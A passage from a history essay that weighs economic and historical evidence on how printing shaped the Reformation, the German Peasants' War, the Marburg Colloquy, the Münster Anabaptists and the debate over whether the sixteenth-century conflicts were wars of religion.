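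Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. The first printers had been Gutenberg's assistants or partners, and they kept the alloys for casting type secret, so the trade spread outwards from the city. If being near Mainz made a city more likely to have a press but did not otherwise affect its religion, then differences in religion that vary with distance from Mainz must come from the presses. Rubin also adjusted for a city's population, political status, university, bishop and trade links, and for its distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, the centres of the German and Swiss reform movements.

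The published version of *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) concludes that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Rubin's drafts contain larger numbers, but those measure different things.

| Version | Comparison | Protestant by | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 draft | Within 10 miles of a press, Holy Roman Empire only | 1600 | 57.4 |
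| 2012 draft | Press in the city | 1530 | 52.1 |
| 2012 draft | Press in the city | 1560 | 43.6 |
| 2012 draft | Press in the city | 1600 | 28.7 |
| 2012 draft, without the instrument | Press in the city | 1600 | 11.0 |
| 2014 article | Press in the city | 1600 | at least 29 |

The highest figure, 52.1, comes from *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2011), which covers a smaller area and counts nearby towns as well as those with their own press. That figure is for the first years of the movement. Rubin thinks the effect faded because more cities acquired presses, politics came to matter more and the Catholic Church fought back.

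A sound instrument must predict the suspected cause well and affect the outcome only through that cause. Distance from Mainz predicts the cause only moderately well. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is between 11 and 14.5 in the 2012 draft, and economists commonly treat anything below 10 as weak. On the second condition, Rubin shows that distance from Mainz does not predict whether a city was self-governing, had a bishop or was growing, once he adjusts for the other factors. This is reassuring, but it covers only what he could measure. Mainz was also the seat of one of Germany's most powerful archbishops, so distance from it might matter for reasons unrelated to printing.

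Even a small violation of the second condition would matter a great deal. The estimate is roughly a ratio:

effect of a press ≈ (effect of distance on being Protestant) ÷ (effect of distance on having a press)

In the draft's figures for 1600, a city about 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was 19 percentage points less likely to have a press. If a press made a city 28.7 points more likely to be Protestant, the farther city would be only about 5.5 points less likely to be Protestant (0.19 × 28.7). If something other than presses caused half of that gap, the estimated effect would fall by half.

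Another reason for caution is that the estimates are much smaller without the instrument, at 11 points for 1600 and almost zero, rather than 52, for 1530. Rubin argues that early presses went to places where the church was strong, which hid their effect. But he had already adjusted for bishops and universities, so any remaining differences in church strength would need a very large effect to explain the gap. For 1600, a standard test does not reject the estimate without the instrument, and an alternative statistical model gives a small negative effect indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error on the 28.7-point estimate also runs from roughly 1 to 56 points, so "at least 29" should not be read as a statistical floor. The results make it likely that early presses helped the Reformation, especially at the start, but do not establish by how much.

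### Competition between printers

Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, looked at how many printers each city had, since a city with one printer might get very different books from a city with five. In a summary for the LSE, they report that book prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for over a century after Gutenberg, or 1.7 percent after allowing for changes in the books themselves. Even the slower rate means a fall of more than 80 percent over a hundred years. When one more printer entered a city, prices there dropped by 25 percent.

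Printers who could no longer earn much on the same books looked for different ones to sell. In an earlier paper, *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold found more Protestant printing in cities that had more competing firms in 1517, when Luther's theses appeared. They classified books as more Protestant or more Catholic by the words in their titles, which were long and descriptive. Cities with more competition and more Protestant printing were also more likely to pass laws committing them to public schooling and poor relief.

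A lively, reform-minded city might attract both more printers and more Protestants, so Dittmar and Seabold looked at what happened after printers died. Dittmar (2015), in *New media, competition and growth*, had found that when the owner of a printing firm died early, his firm's output collapsed, but new firms moved in and the city ended up with more competition. The date of one man's death has little to do with his neighbours' religious opinions, so changes that follow it are better evidence of cause. An epidemic could weaken the argument by killing a printer and changing what his customers wanted to read in the same year. Even so, this evidence is more direct than distance from Mainz, because it concerns the book trade and what printers published.

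Competition also made censorship harder. A duke or bishop could pressure a single printer, but when a town had several, each had reason to fear that a rival would take the business he refused. Becker and colleagues report that competition mattered most in cities ruled by a prince. In self-governing cities, ideas apparently moved more freely even with little competition.

### German replaces Latin

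The Reformation in turn changed what printers published. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) uses a catalogue of all known titles from the period to compare cities that became Protestant with cities that stayed Catholic. The two groups followed similar trends until 1517, and only a third of works printed in the decade before then were in the vernacular. In the decade after 1517, vernacular religious printing grew by 50 percent more in the Protestant cities, relative to its earlier level. Other vernacular printing also grew more there, by 26 percent over three decades. Latin printing showed no such difference, so Protestant cities were not simply printing more of everything.

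Catholic cities followed, and by 1558 to 1577 they were producing over 50 percent more religious works in the vernacular than before the Reformation. Those near a Protestant city changed faster in the first two decades, which suggests that competition between churches also pushed Catholic printers towards German. Differences between German dialects had been another barrier. Among Protestant cities, those with a dialect close to Wittenberg's saw larger increases, which fits the view that Luther's written German gave printers a usable standard. Latin recovered for a time late in the sixteenth century, and German became permanently dominant only in the middle of the seventeenth.

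### Students, preachers and princes

Personal contact is a rival explanation for how the Reformation spread. In Rubin's results for 1600, distance from Wittenberg matters far more than distance from Mainz. A city 2.7 times as far from Wittenberg was about 34 percentage points less likely to be Protestant, while the same increase in distance from Mainz was associated with the 5.5-point difference mentioned above. Printers could reprint pamphlets anywhere, so such a strong link to Wittenberg suggests that people also spread the movement in person. In Nuremberg, for instance, powerful friends of Luther appointed preachers who shared his views.

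In a 2012 study summarised by Becker and colleagues, Kim and Pfaff used enrolment records to trace where students from 457 towns in the Empire had gone to university. Towns that had sent more students to Wittenberg or Basel, where reformers taught, were more likely to adopt the Reformation, while towns that had sent more to Cologne or Louvain, which were strongly Catholic, were less likely to adopt it. The pattern held after they allowed for distance, but it does not show that students persuaded their towns to adopt the Reformation, because families who already favoured reform may have chosen Wittenberg for their sons.

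The two explanations are broadly compatible. Edwards points out that most of Luther's followers never met him, wrote to him or heard him preach, so they must have learned his views from print or from people who had read him. Students who came home from Wittenberg could supplement the pamphlets by explaining them, preaching from them and answering objections.

Becker and colleagues stress that enthusiasm for Luther was much more widespread than the adoption of Protestantism. Some princes imposed the new church on unwilling subjects, and others refused it to subjects who wanted it. Davide Cantoni found that a prince was much more likely to adopt the Reformation if a neighbouring ruler already had, probably because defying a Catholic emperor was less dangerous when others were doing it too.

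## The German Peasants' War, 1524 to 1525

While princes and city councils were deciding whether to adopt the Reformation, villagers in south-western Germany began using scripture against their landlords. Their revolt started near the Swiss border in the summer of 1524, spread over half of the Holy Roman Empire by the following spring and ended in the Austrian Alps in 1526. Kümin estimates in *The Great German Peasants' War* (2025) that well over 100,000 people took up arms. The revolt is the clearest case of lay people drawing a political programme from the Bible, and it can also be used to test how much that programme had to do with the fighting.

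### From local complaints to divine law

The first rising had little to do with scripture. In June 1524 the serfs of Stühlingen, near the upper Rhine, rebelled after the countess of Lupfen reportedly made them gather snail shells to use as thread bobbins at her court. According to the London Review of Books' *Summer of Fire and Blood*, the nobility there received 62 complaints, which Roper (discussed below) regards as an indictment of a whole system. Peter Blickle, the most influential modern historian of the war, writes in *Bauernkrieg in Oberschwaben* that the complaints were about harsh serfdom, unfair taxes and bad justice. The peasants later took them to the Imperial Chamber Court, the most respected court in the Empire.

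Around Christmas, peasants also began to meet at Baltringen, near Ulm. By the middle of February they and their neighbours in Upper Swabia had submitted some 300 sets of grievances to the Swabian League, an alliance of cities, monasteries and nobles that kept the peace in the region. Most followed the old pattern of villagers petitioning their own lord about their own customs. The people of Mittelbiberach, for instance, complained that the bailiff now made the rules for woods and fields alone, when the village had always had a say.

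The League's councillors proposed sending these disputes to the Chamber Court too. The peasants' captain, Huldrich Schmid, refused and demanded a judgment by "divine law". The League's envoys asked him who would pronounce it, since God would hardly come down from heaven to hold a hearing. Schmid replied that he would have priests pray for God to point out learned and pious men who could decide the quarrel by scripture. Johannes Kessler, a St Gallen chronicler who later knew some of the peasants' delegates, reported this exchange, so the wording may not be exact.

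The envoys were being sarcastic, but they had found the weak point in the demand, which was that no court had a procedure for applying divine law. Schmid wanted to replace the lords' judges with theologians, so even under his plan ordinary readers would not have made the final decision. In March about fifty delegates from three peasant bands met in a guild hall in Memmingen and drew up a list of reformers who should rule on their demands. It included Luther, his colleague Philipp Melanchthon and the better-known reformers of the south, but no leading Catholic theologian.

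### The Twelve Articles

The delegates' common programme was the Twelve Articles. Its main author was Sebastian Lotzer, a journeyman furrier from Memmingen who was the Baltringen band's secretary and had already published pamphlets for the Reformation. Historians have often credited the preamble to the town's preacher, Christoph Schappeler, but Kaufmann doubts that he was a co-author. Lotzer's *Grievances and Demands*, an edited English text, dates the draft to between 27 February and 1 March 1525 and counts twenty-five printings within weeks. Kaufmann, cited in Micklich's (2025) introduction to *Against the Bands of Peasants*, places the first edition in the first or second week of March and counts twenty-four editions in all.

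Some editions had Bible references in the margins beside the demands. The Oxford historian Lyndal Roper describes how a reader could hold the pamphlet and point to a demand, then to the passages that supported it (*How the German Peasants' War Exposed 16th-Century Europe's Fragile Foundations*, an extract from her 2025 history of the war). Much of the argument was also in the main text.

| Article | Demand | Argument in the text |
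|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each community chooses its pastor and may dismiss him | He should teach the gospel without human additions |
| 2 | The grain tithe supports the pastor and the poor; nobody pays the "small" tithe | The Old Testament establishes the grain tithe, but God created cattle for people's free use |
| 3 | An end to serfdom | Christ redeemed everyone by shedding his blood |
| 4 | Freedom to hunt and fish | God gave man dominion over the animals |
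| 5 | Woods return to the community unless the lord bought them | Nobles have taken all the woods for themselves |
| 8 | Fair rents | The labourer is worthy of his hire |
| 9 | Punishment under the old written law | Judges now punish from ill will or favour |
| 10 | Common meadows and fields return to the community | They once belonged to it |

Carleton College's *12 Articles of the Upper Swabian Peasants* says that nearly all the peasants' arguments rest on the Bible, or on the lack of any biblical reason for a burden. That is true of the most radical demands, but the articles on woods, punishments and common land appeal to purchase, precedent and written law, as an ordinary village petition would have done.

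Scripture also limited what the peasants asked for. They agreed to keep paying the grain tithe because they found it in the Bible, and they promised to obey their "elected and regular authorities" in everything proper to a Christian. They said the lords should release them from serfdom unless someone could show from the gospel that they were serfs.

In the twelfth article, the peasants promised to withdraw any demand that "a clear explanation of the Scripture" proved wrong. Luther had set much the same condition at Worms four years earlier. The peasants also reserved the right to add new complaints if they found support for them in scripture.

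Most rebels could not have read the pamphlet. Roper notes that rebels everywhere acknowledged the Articles, even where people did not know exactly what was in them. Bands elsewhere revised the text to suit themselves. In Franconia the rebels adopted a milder version, the Amorbach Articles, which kept existing lordships in place until a general reform of the Empire. They made local nobles swear to it, and even the Archbishop of Mainz's deputy accepted it. Berthold had issued his edict against German translations as Archbishop of Mainz forty years earlier.

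### Luther's replies

Luther first answered the peasants in the *Admonition to Peace*, which he wrote in April 1525 after they asked him to judge their demands. According to bavarikon's *Martin Luther, Ermahnung zum Frieden, Augsburg 1525*, he showed some understanding for their cause and had not yet heard of the violence. He accepted that they could protest against injustice by appealing to natural law, but denied that they could do so as Christians. He told them to "leave the name of Christian out of it", however good their cause, because Christians fought with the cross and with suffering. His main conclusion was that the gospel gave them no claim to worldly rights.

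From 16 April to 6 May, Luther travelled through Thuringia, in central Germany, where crowds threatened and mocked him when he preached against the revolt. A second tract, *Against the Robbing and Murdering Hordes of Peasants*, went to press soon after he got home. It first appeared as an appendix to the *Admonition*, but most printers sold it separately. In it, Luther charged the rebels with breaking their oaths of obedience, robbing monasteries and castles, and, worst of all in his view, using the gospel to excuse both crimes.

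Luther also disputed the peasants' reading of particular texts. Some peasants cited Genesis to argue that God had created all things free and common, and held that baptism made all Christians alike. Luther answered that "baptism does not make men free in body and property, but in soul". He added that the first Christians had shared their own goods and had not demanded those of Pilate and Herod. He countered the peasants with Romans 13, where Paul tells everyone to submit to the higher powers.

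Luther then told the princes that a ruler who did not tolerate the gospel could punish the rebels without offering them a hearing. A Christian ruler should first pray and offer the peasants terms, even though they did not deserve them, and then use the sword. Luther urged anyone who could to "smite, slay and stab, secretly or openly", and wrote that a man who died fighting on the rulers' side might be a true martyr.

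Luther had defied pope and emperor based on his own reading of scripture. He now called the peasants' reading blasphemy and left the matter to princes, including Catholic princes who had banned his New Testament. He could reply that the peasants had taken up arms before anyone had finished answering them. Micklich also reports Kaufmann's judgment that Luther's basic political theology had not changed. Luther had always meant spiritual freedom by Christian freedom, and he had never approved of revolt.

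But Luther had encouraged the peasants more than this defence suggests. He had taught that a congregation could judge doctrine and choose its own pastor, which was the substance of the first article. He had also held that scripture interprets itself. If so, he and Lotzer should have been able to agree on what Christian freedom meant for a serf. They did not, and no authority existed that both sides would obey. In July, after critics in his own camp had objected to the tract's tone, Luther defended it in an *Open Letter on the Harsh Book*. The churches that followed him began to trust untaught readers less.

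### The dead and the damage

The princes were already winning. On 15 May the armies of Hesse and Saxony destroyed a peasant force at Frankenhausen in Thuringia, killing 5,000 to 7,000 people. Luther's tract had been in print for only about a week, so Kaufmann concludes that it cannot have started the campaign. Many contemporaries nevertheless held Luther responsible for the massacre.

Roper estimates that between 70,000 and 100,000 peasants died, perhaps 1 percent of the population in the area of the war, but nobody counted the dead. The higher figure goes back at least to the contemporary chronicler Lorenz Fries, who wrote of a flood of blood in which more than 100,000 people had drowned. His line, which Endres quotes in *Der Bauernkrieg in Franken*, reads more like an expression of horror than a count.

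The estimates are hard to reconcile. If only a little over 100,000 people had joined the revolt, 100,000 deaths would have meant that nearly all of them died. Yet many rebels went home alive, including most of the 12,000 at Weingarten in Upper Swabia, who disbanded under a treaty in April. So either far more people took part, or the death toll includes many villagers and prisoners, or it is too high. The percentage is also rough. Edwards's pamphlet figures imply an Empire of about 12 million people. If half of them lived in the war zone, 1 percent would be 60,000. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than Kümin's "tens of thousands".

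The best-known quantitative study from the anniversary year, Wahl's *The Long-Run Effects of Popular Uprisings* (2025), examines the war's effects. Wahl used records of construction in German towns from 1225 to 1825 to compare places inside and outside the conflict zone, before and after the war. Construction fell inside the zone and stayed lower. The southern region accounts for this result, and Wahl found no significant effect in the north. The affected towns appear to have had fewer highly educated people and fewer members of the political elite afterwards, which might explain the decline. Even better construction data would not show whether rents or preaching caused the war.

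The political results varied. Some lords made no concessions, while others reduced death duties or remedied other abuses. In the Grisons, a self-governing region of the Alps, articles passed in 1524 and 1526 gave parishioners the right to elect their clergy and took away the bishop's secular powers. Kümin thinks that elsewhere the peasants' defeat cooled rural enthusiasm for the Reformation. In *Luther on Peasants and Princes*, Kolb (2017) is less convinced, citing the church historian Franz Lau, who documented many cases of ordinary people pressing for Luther's reforms in the 1530s and 1540s.

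### The Catholic case against Luther

Luther's opponents blamed him for the war. Hieronymus Emser, who had attacked his New Testament, argued that Luther's doctrine of the priesthood of all believers had turned laymen into priests and peasants into princes. Johann Cochlaeus, a Catholic theologian, reprinted *Against the Robbing and Murdering Hordes* in Cologne at the end of July, without the milder *Admonition* that Luther had issued with it. He divided the tract into 31 passages and answered each one. A Latin version, *Adversus Latrocinantes et Raptorias Cohortes Rusticorum*, followed in August.

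Cochlaeus accused Luther of preaching false freedom, insulting the princes in print until their subjects despised them, and then changing sides. He considered Luther worse than Thomas Müntzer, the radical preacher who had led the rebels in Thuringia, because Müntzer had stirred up one region and Luther the whole nation.

Parts of this are good evidence. Cochlaeus knew Luther's work well and drew on more than twenty of his writings and sermons. Luther had insulted the princes, and the peasants had borrowed his language. But Cochlaeus also quoted Luther as writing that no law of men or angels could bind a Christian unless the Christian wished it. Micklich could not find the sentence in the book Cochlaeus named and thinks Cochlaeus joined two separate passages, one of which was about the words of God, not laws.

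Critics were calling revolt the fruit of the new teaching before most of the violence took place, and the peasants complained of this in the preamble to the Twelve Articles. Emser and Cochlaeus had opposed Luther for years and would probably have blamed him for any rising, so their verdict is little evidence beyond the passages they cite. Not all later Catholic writers agreed with them. According to Catholic Answers' *War of the Peasants (1524-25)* (2019), religious and political prejudice has distorted the debate, and most scholars attribute the revolt mainly to economic distress.

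Luther's side also looked for a single culprit. Luther blamed Müntzer, whom he called the "archdevil" at Mühlhausen. The princes executed Müntzer on 27 May, and Melanchthon published a hostile history of him that summer. Müntzer is a poor example of what Bible reading does to people, because he held that scripture only points to the path to faith, and that faith itself comes from God's Spirit speaking within the believer.

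### How much did the new reading cause?

German peasants had revolted many times before Luther. In 1406, peasants in the Allgäu, south of Memmingen, burned nobles' castles and formed a league. The Swabian League burned villages to put down another rising there in 1492. Peasants wrecked the abbot of St Gallen's new buildings at Rorschach in 1489. Conspiracies and small revolts called the *Bundschuh*, after the peasant's laced boot, followed along the upper Rhine in the early 1500s. Hans Böhm's promise in 1476 to abolish taxes and class distinctions had already shown that radical hopes did not depend on a printed Bible.

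The grievances behind these revolts remained in 1524, and some had worsened. Nobles were tightening serfdom, restricting marriages and taking a family's best animal when a tenant died. In much of Thuringia, heirs divided the land into ever smaller farms and more people had no land, according to the Thüringer Landesamt für Statistik, the state's statistics office. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, notes that peasants did not revolt where they already largely governed themselves, as in Switzerland, although Kümin writes that unrest reached the north-east of the Swiss Confederation. Zwingli was preaching reform in Zürich at the time, so evangelical preaching alone evidently did not produce a general war.

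Blickle attributes the war to these grievances combined with the new preaching. Customs differed between villages, so a petition based on custom concerned only one village and its lord, while an argument from divine law applied to every serf and every lord. Blickle held that this gave the peasants a new basis for acting together, and his 1975 book called the result a revolution of the "common man", a term he used for townspeople as well as peasants. Roper goes further and considers the war unthinkable without Luther's ideas. She adds that peasants had already applied this theology to farming in their own complaints before Lotzer did.

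The historian Gerd Schwerhoff is more sceptical. He points out that few complaints in the grievance lists concern religion in the narrow sense. Most are about serfdom, hunting, timber, grazing and dues, and theology mainly frames them. He also stresses that the movement was divided, that bands forced many people to join and that the rebels had no common vision.

The order of events fits Blickle's explanation better than a purely religious or purely economic one. The revolt began at Stühlingen and had spread to the Hegau, the Klettgau and the Black Forest by the end of 1524, before the Twelve Articles existed. It became a mass movement only in March and April 1525, when the Articles were circulating in print. A shortage of troops could also explain this timing. The emperor's troops were fighting in Italy until late February and the Swabian League was short of soldiers, so peasants could take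 monasteries and castles with little resistance. But the shortage does not explain why bands hundreds of miles apart adopted the same document.

The new reading of scripture therefore probably did more to widen the revolt than to start it. It is hard to say how much more, because preaching, print and military weakness coincided within the same few weeks. A firmer estimate would require comparing villages with similar lords and dues, only some of which had an evangelical preacher before the fighting began.

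## Protestant disagreement and the wars of religion

Luther could dismiss the rebels of 1525 as untrained readers using scripture to seek lower rents, but he could not say the same of Huldrych Zwingli, the reformer of Zürich, who argued from the Greek New Testament and shared most of Luther's beliefs. In the mid-1520s the two men fell out over the Lord's Supper, the service of bread and wine that recalls Christ's last meal with his disciples, when he broke bread and said, "This is my body." Luther held that Christ's body was truly present in the bread, while Zwingli held that the bread only represented it.

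### The Marburg Colloquy

At first the two sides argued mostly in print. In *Debating the Sacraments*, Burnett (2019) analysed 372 titles that contributed to the debate on the Lord's Supper, in 905 printings from 1525 to 1529. She describes a crisis of authority, because both sides had rejected the old church's ways of settling doctrine and could appeal only to scripture. By her account, the dispute could no longer be resolved by the time the leaders met.

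Landgrave Philip of Hesse, whose army had helped destroy the peasants at Frankenhausen, was more hopeful. He wanted a military alliance of all Protestants, and in October 1529 he brought the two sides together in his castle at Marburg. *Dies Ist Mein Leib* quotes a letter to Zwingli in which Philip expected that they could compare the disputed articles with scripture, reach "a common Christian understanding" and then deal with the Catholics.

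When Luther and Zwingli met at Marburg in 1529, conditions for agreement were about as good as they could be. Both sides were learned, accepted the same authority and had a strong political reason to settle. Beto (1945), in *The Marburg Colloquy of 1529*, compared the eyewitness accounts and found that when Zwingli and Luther's colleague Melanchthon talked privately on the first day, they agreed on everything except the Lord's Supper.

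Luther opened the main debate by chalking "This is my body" on the table. Zwingli and his ally Johannes Oecolampadius, the reformer of Basel, tried to show from other passages that the words could not be taken literally. This account draws on Beto and on Osiander's report in *The Marburg Colloquy*. Osiander, a Lutheran preacher who was present for most of the debate, wrote the report for the Nuremberg city council.

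| Passage | Zwingli and Oecolampadius | Luther |
|---|---|---|
| "I am the true vine" (John 15:1) | Christ used figures of speech, so "This is my body" may be one | The Bible contains figures of speech, but anyone who claims to have found one must prove that no other reading is possible |
| "The flesh is of no use" (John 6:63) | Eating Christ's body would do no good, so he cannot have meant it | The verse is about sinful human nature, not Christ's body or the Supper |
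| Christ was tempted as we are, "but was without sin" (Hebrews 4:15) | His body was like ours, and ours can be in only one place | The likeness has limits, and God can keep a body in many places or in none |
| Christ "sat at the right hand of God" (Mark 16:19) | His body is in heaven, so it is not in the bread | This could be as figurative as they said "This is my body" was |

Each side read some sentences literally and others figuratively, but they disagreed about when a reader may do which. Luther's rule was to keep to the plain words unless someone proved them impossible. Zwingli and Oecolampadius wanted the words to fit what the rest of the Bible taught about Christ's body. Another verse could not have decided between these rules, because each side would have read it by its own rule.

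They also disagreed about who had to prove what. Zwingli asked Luther to show from scripture that Christ's body had ever been in several places at once. Luther replied that Zwingli had undertaken to prove him wrong and must do so. When Zwingli complained that Luther had cited no scripture, Luther lifted the velvet tablecloth and pointed to the chalked words. Zwingli had already accused Melanchthon of begging the question in much the same way. The accusation was fair, because a reader must already take the words literally for them to prove that the body is present.

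Nothing outside the Bible could settle the matter. Oecolampadius and Zwingli appealed to reason, and Luther answered that "reason, philosophy, and mathematics have no place here." The two sides spent most of Sunday on passages from Augustine and other early Christian writers. Luther said that Augustine himself had told readers to believe only authors who could prove their points from scripture, which led back to the disputed text. The two sides also had no judge they would both obey. When Martin Bucer of Strasbourg asked Luther to confirm that his city's preachers taught correctly, Luther said, "I am neither your Lord nor your judge."

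The Lutherans and the Swiss did not even agree on who had won the debate. Osiander, on the Lutheran side, thought the Swiss had held back most of their case because they feared it would not stand up to questioning. In a letter in *The Marburg Colloquy*, Zwingli described Luther as publicly beaten and claimed that almost the whole court of Hesse had deserted him.

Ten theologians nevertheless signed fifteen articles on 3 October. They agreed on fourteen and on much of the fifteenth, including that lay people should receive the wine as well as the bread. They left open only whether Christ's body and blood were "corporally present". Their agreement drew on earlier church teaching as well as the Bible. The first article, on the Trinity, cites the Council of Nicaea, a fourth-century meeting of bishops, so on this point the reformers were keeping an interpretation that the old church had settled.

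Because of the remaining difference, Luther's party refused to share communion with the Swiss. Beto reports that when someone raised the alliance again soon afterwards, the Lutherans said they would rather make an agreement with the heathen. In 1531 Zwingli died in battle against the Catholic Swiss cantons. German History in Documents and Images traces the later division of Protestants into Lutheran and Reformed churches to the Lutherans' quarrel with the Swiss. People often call the Reformed churches Calvinist, after John Calvin, who led the church in Geneva from the 1540s.

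### The Anabaptists and Münster

Luther and Zwingli did agree that infant baptism was right, but their opponents had a strong argument from the New Testament. The Marburg Articles themselves quote Mark 16:16, which promises salvation to whoever believes and is baptised. The opponents pointed out that belief comes first in that verse, that a baby cannot believe, and that the New Testament never plainly describes an infant being baptised. They therefore baptised adults who professed their faith. Their enemies called them Anabaptists, or rebaptisers, although the Anabaptists did not count the ceremony performed on a baby as a baptism.

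Defenders of infant baptism replied that the apostles had baptised whole households, and that baptism had replaced circumcision, which Jewish boys received as babies. Both arguments depend on inference. Luther and Zwingli had taught people to reject church customs that lacked support in scripture, and the Anabaptists applied that test to a custom both men wanted to keep.

Infant baptism also made every child a member of the same church as its neighbours. Many Anabaptists wanted a church of committed believers, separate from the state, and some refused to swear oaths or serve as magistrates. After the Peasants' War, rulers saw this as sedition. Authorities in Zwingli's Zürich drowned Felix Manz, one of the first Anabaptist leaders, in January 1527. In 1529 the Diet of Speyer ordered the death penalty for Anabaptists throughout the Empire, according to the church history on CCEL, an online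 library of Christian texts. Protestants got their name from the Lutheran princes' protest at the same diet against its ban on further reform.

In February 1534 Anabaptists took control of the city council in Münster, in north-western Germany. Followers of the preacher Melchior Hoffman believed the city was the New Jerusalem, where God's kingdom was about to begin. *Münster Anabaptists*, an article in the Mennonite encyclopedia GAMEO, describes large numbers of persecuted Dutch believers trying to reach the city, though the authorities stopped most of those who came by sea. Anabaptists had originally held that Christians should not resist violence, but this principle weakened as preachers taught that believers, the "children of Jacob", would help God destroy the "children of Esau".

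Münster's Catholic prince-bishop laid siege to the city. Its new Anabaptist rulers made adult baptism compulsory and held goods in common, as Cambridge University Library's *The Anabaptist kingdom of Münster* recounts. Their prophet, the Dutchman Jan Matthijs, walked out of the gates at Easter expecting to meet the returning Christ, and the bishop's soldiers killed him. Deutschlandmuseum's *Theocracy in Münster Badge* attributes the later introduction of polygamy to the city's large surplus of women. Scholars cited in Anabaptist World's *What was the Anabaptist kingdom of Münster* think many of these marriages existed only to provide for single women. But Matthijs's successor, Jan van Leiden, took sixteen wives and beheaded one of them himself. The bishop's troops stormed the starving city in June 1535, after a deserter showed them the weak points in its defences.

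The people of Münster soon lost the freedom to interpret scripture for themselves, so the city is a poor example of what happens when everyone has that freedom. Fischer (2004), in *Die Täufer in Münster (1534/35)*, divides the regime into rule by an elected council until April 1534, then by a body of elders, and from September by a king. The movement had begun by rejecting the authority of priests, but within seven months it was obeying one man who claimed to speak for God.

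Most Anabaptists took no part in the Münster rebellion, and afterwards the movement largely returned to non-violence. Menno Simons, a Dutch priest who joined it in 1536, taught his followers, later called Mennonites, to refuse to bear arms. But rulers remembered Münster for a long time. In France, Protestants spent decades denying that their faith led to rebellion (Benedict, 2016, *Were the French Wars of Religion Really Wars of Religion?*).

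### Confessions and the Peace of Augsburg

Protestant rulers needed to define more clearly what their churches taught. In 1530 the Lutheran princes and cities presented Emperor Charles V with the Augsburg Confession, a statement of doctrine written mostly by Melanchthon. It affirmed that Christ's body was present in the Lord's Supper and condemned the Anabaptists by name. Zwingli sent the emperor his own statement, and four southern cities led by Strasbourg submitted another.

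Once a territory had a confession, a Lutheran pastor no longer had to defend his reading of the Bible against every possible alternative, because his ruler could check whether his teaching matched the confession. The Bible remained the higher authority in theory, but the clergy were expected to read it according to the confession.

The Augsburg Confession could not end disagreement altogether, because people had to interpret it as well as scripture. In 1540 Melanchthon reworded its article on the Lord's Supper so that many Reformed theologians could accept it. Frederick III, ruler of the Palatinate, introduced Reformed teaching there in the 1560s but insisted that he still held to the confession.

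Charles V defeated the Protestant princes in a war of 1546–47 but could not make their subjects Catholic again. The Peace of Augsburg (1555) recognised two faiths in the Empire, Catholicism and the faith of the Augsburg Confession. Each lay prince could choose between them for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. Self-governing cities where both churches already held services had to keep both. A bishop who became Protestant was supposed to give up his office and its lands, though Protestants never fully accepted this rule.

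The Peace of Augsburg settled who would decide a territory's religion without trying to settle which church was right. The only choice it gave ordinary believers was to move, and it left out the Anabaptists and the Reformed. The Reformed gained legal recognition only in 1648, after the Thirty Years' War. Even so, the Empire avoided another general religious war for more than sixty years while its churches' major disputes about scripture remained unresolved.

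### Did printing cause the wars of religion?

In a common account of how the press led to the wars, printing gave people the Bible and cheap religious polemic, readers disagreed, nobody could settle their disagreements, and rival churches formed and fought. The historian Brad Gregory makes the best-known recent case for the middle steps in *The Unintended Reformation* (2012). He argues that people who rejected Rome disagreed about the Bible from the early 1520s onwards, and that appeals to reason or the Holy Spirit only gave them more to disagree about. In his view, relying on scripture alone naturally produced an open-ended variety of Protestant beliefs, and Lutheran and Reformed churches looked united because rulers supported them and suppressed everyone else.

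Marburg and the Anabaptists fit this argument well. But Gregory mainly criticizes the principle of *sola scriptura*, not the press. Disagreement also does not have to become violent, since few Anabaptists fought anyone.

France supplies better evidence that religious disagreement led to violence. Catholics and Reformed Protestants, known as Huguenots, fought eight civil wars there from 1562 to 1598. In Benedict's account of how the conflict began, Calvin's followers believed that the Bible set out the correct form of worship and that they could found churches in defiance of the king. When the authorities arrested some of them, others posted armed guards or broke into jails. Converts who no longer took "This is my body" to mean that Christ was physically present in the bread sometimes tore it from a priest's hands and trampled on it. Horrified Catholics feared that God would punish the whole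 town, and some preachers told them to punish the heretics themselves if the courts would not.

The dates are harder to explain if printing simply caused the wars. The French wars began about a century after Gutenberg's Bible and forty years after Luther's pamphlets. The Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, and the English Civil War came later still. Defenders of the claim can answer that rival churches needed time to grow, and that fighting had broken out in Switzerland by 1531 and Germany by 1546. But the delay leaves room for other causes. In France, the king died of a jousting wound in 1559 and was succeeded by young heirs, and peace with Spain had just left the nobles without a foreign war to fight. The last and longest of the French civil wars might not have happened if Henry III had had a son, because without one his heir was a Protestant.

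Participants also fought over power and taxes. Conspirators who tried to seize the young French king in 1560 said they would never have taken up arms over religion alone, and that they also opposed the Guise family's control of the government. In the fifth civil war, Huguenots allied with discontented Catholic nobles, and the Venetian ambassador noted that they said little about religion. The Catholic League of 1585 wanted to keep a Protestant off the throne, but it also protested against recent tax increases.

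Alliances often crossed religious lines. An article in Convivium notes that Catholic France allied with the Muslim Ottomans against the Catholic Charles V, whose troops sacked Rome. In the Thirty Years' War, France joined Lutheran Sweden against the Catholic Habsburgs. *The Myth of Religious Violence* (Cavanaugh, 2009) collects more than forty cases that do not fit a contest between Catholics and Protestants.

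Cavanaugh, a theologian, also objects to the term "religious war". He argues that people in the sixteenth century had no clear division between religion and politics, so historians cannot separate a religious cause from the others. He does not claim that the wars were really about politics or that the churches were innocent. Rulers had begun to take power from the church and local elites before the Reformation, and he thinks resistance to this process explains much of the violence. In his account, the modern state helped cause the wars, so the familiar story that it rescued Europe from religious fanatics gives it too much credit.

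Benedict calls this argument stimulating but misguided. References to "two religions" in the kingdom already appeared in French documents by about 1560, and the conspirators of that year distinguished the reform of the gospel from their "civil and political cause". In the edict that ended the first civil war, the crown blamed differences of religious opinion. In 1593 a Catholic nobleman who had changed sides wrote that continuing to fight would no longer be "a war of religion" but one of state and ambition.

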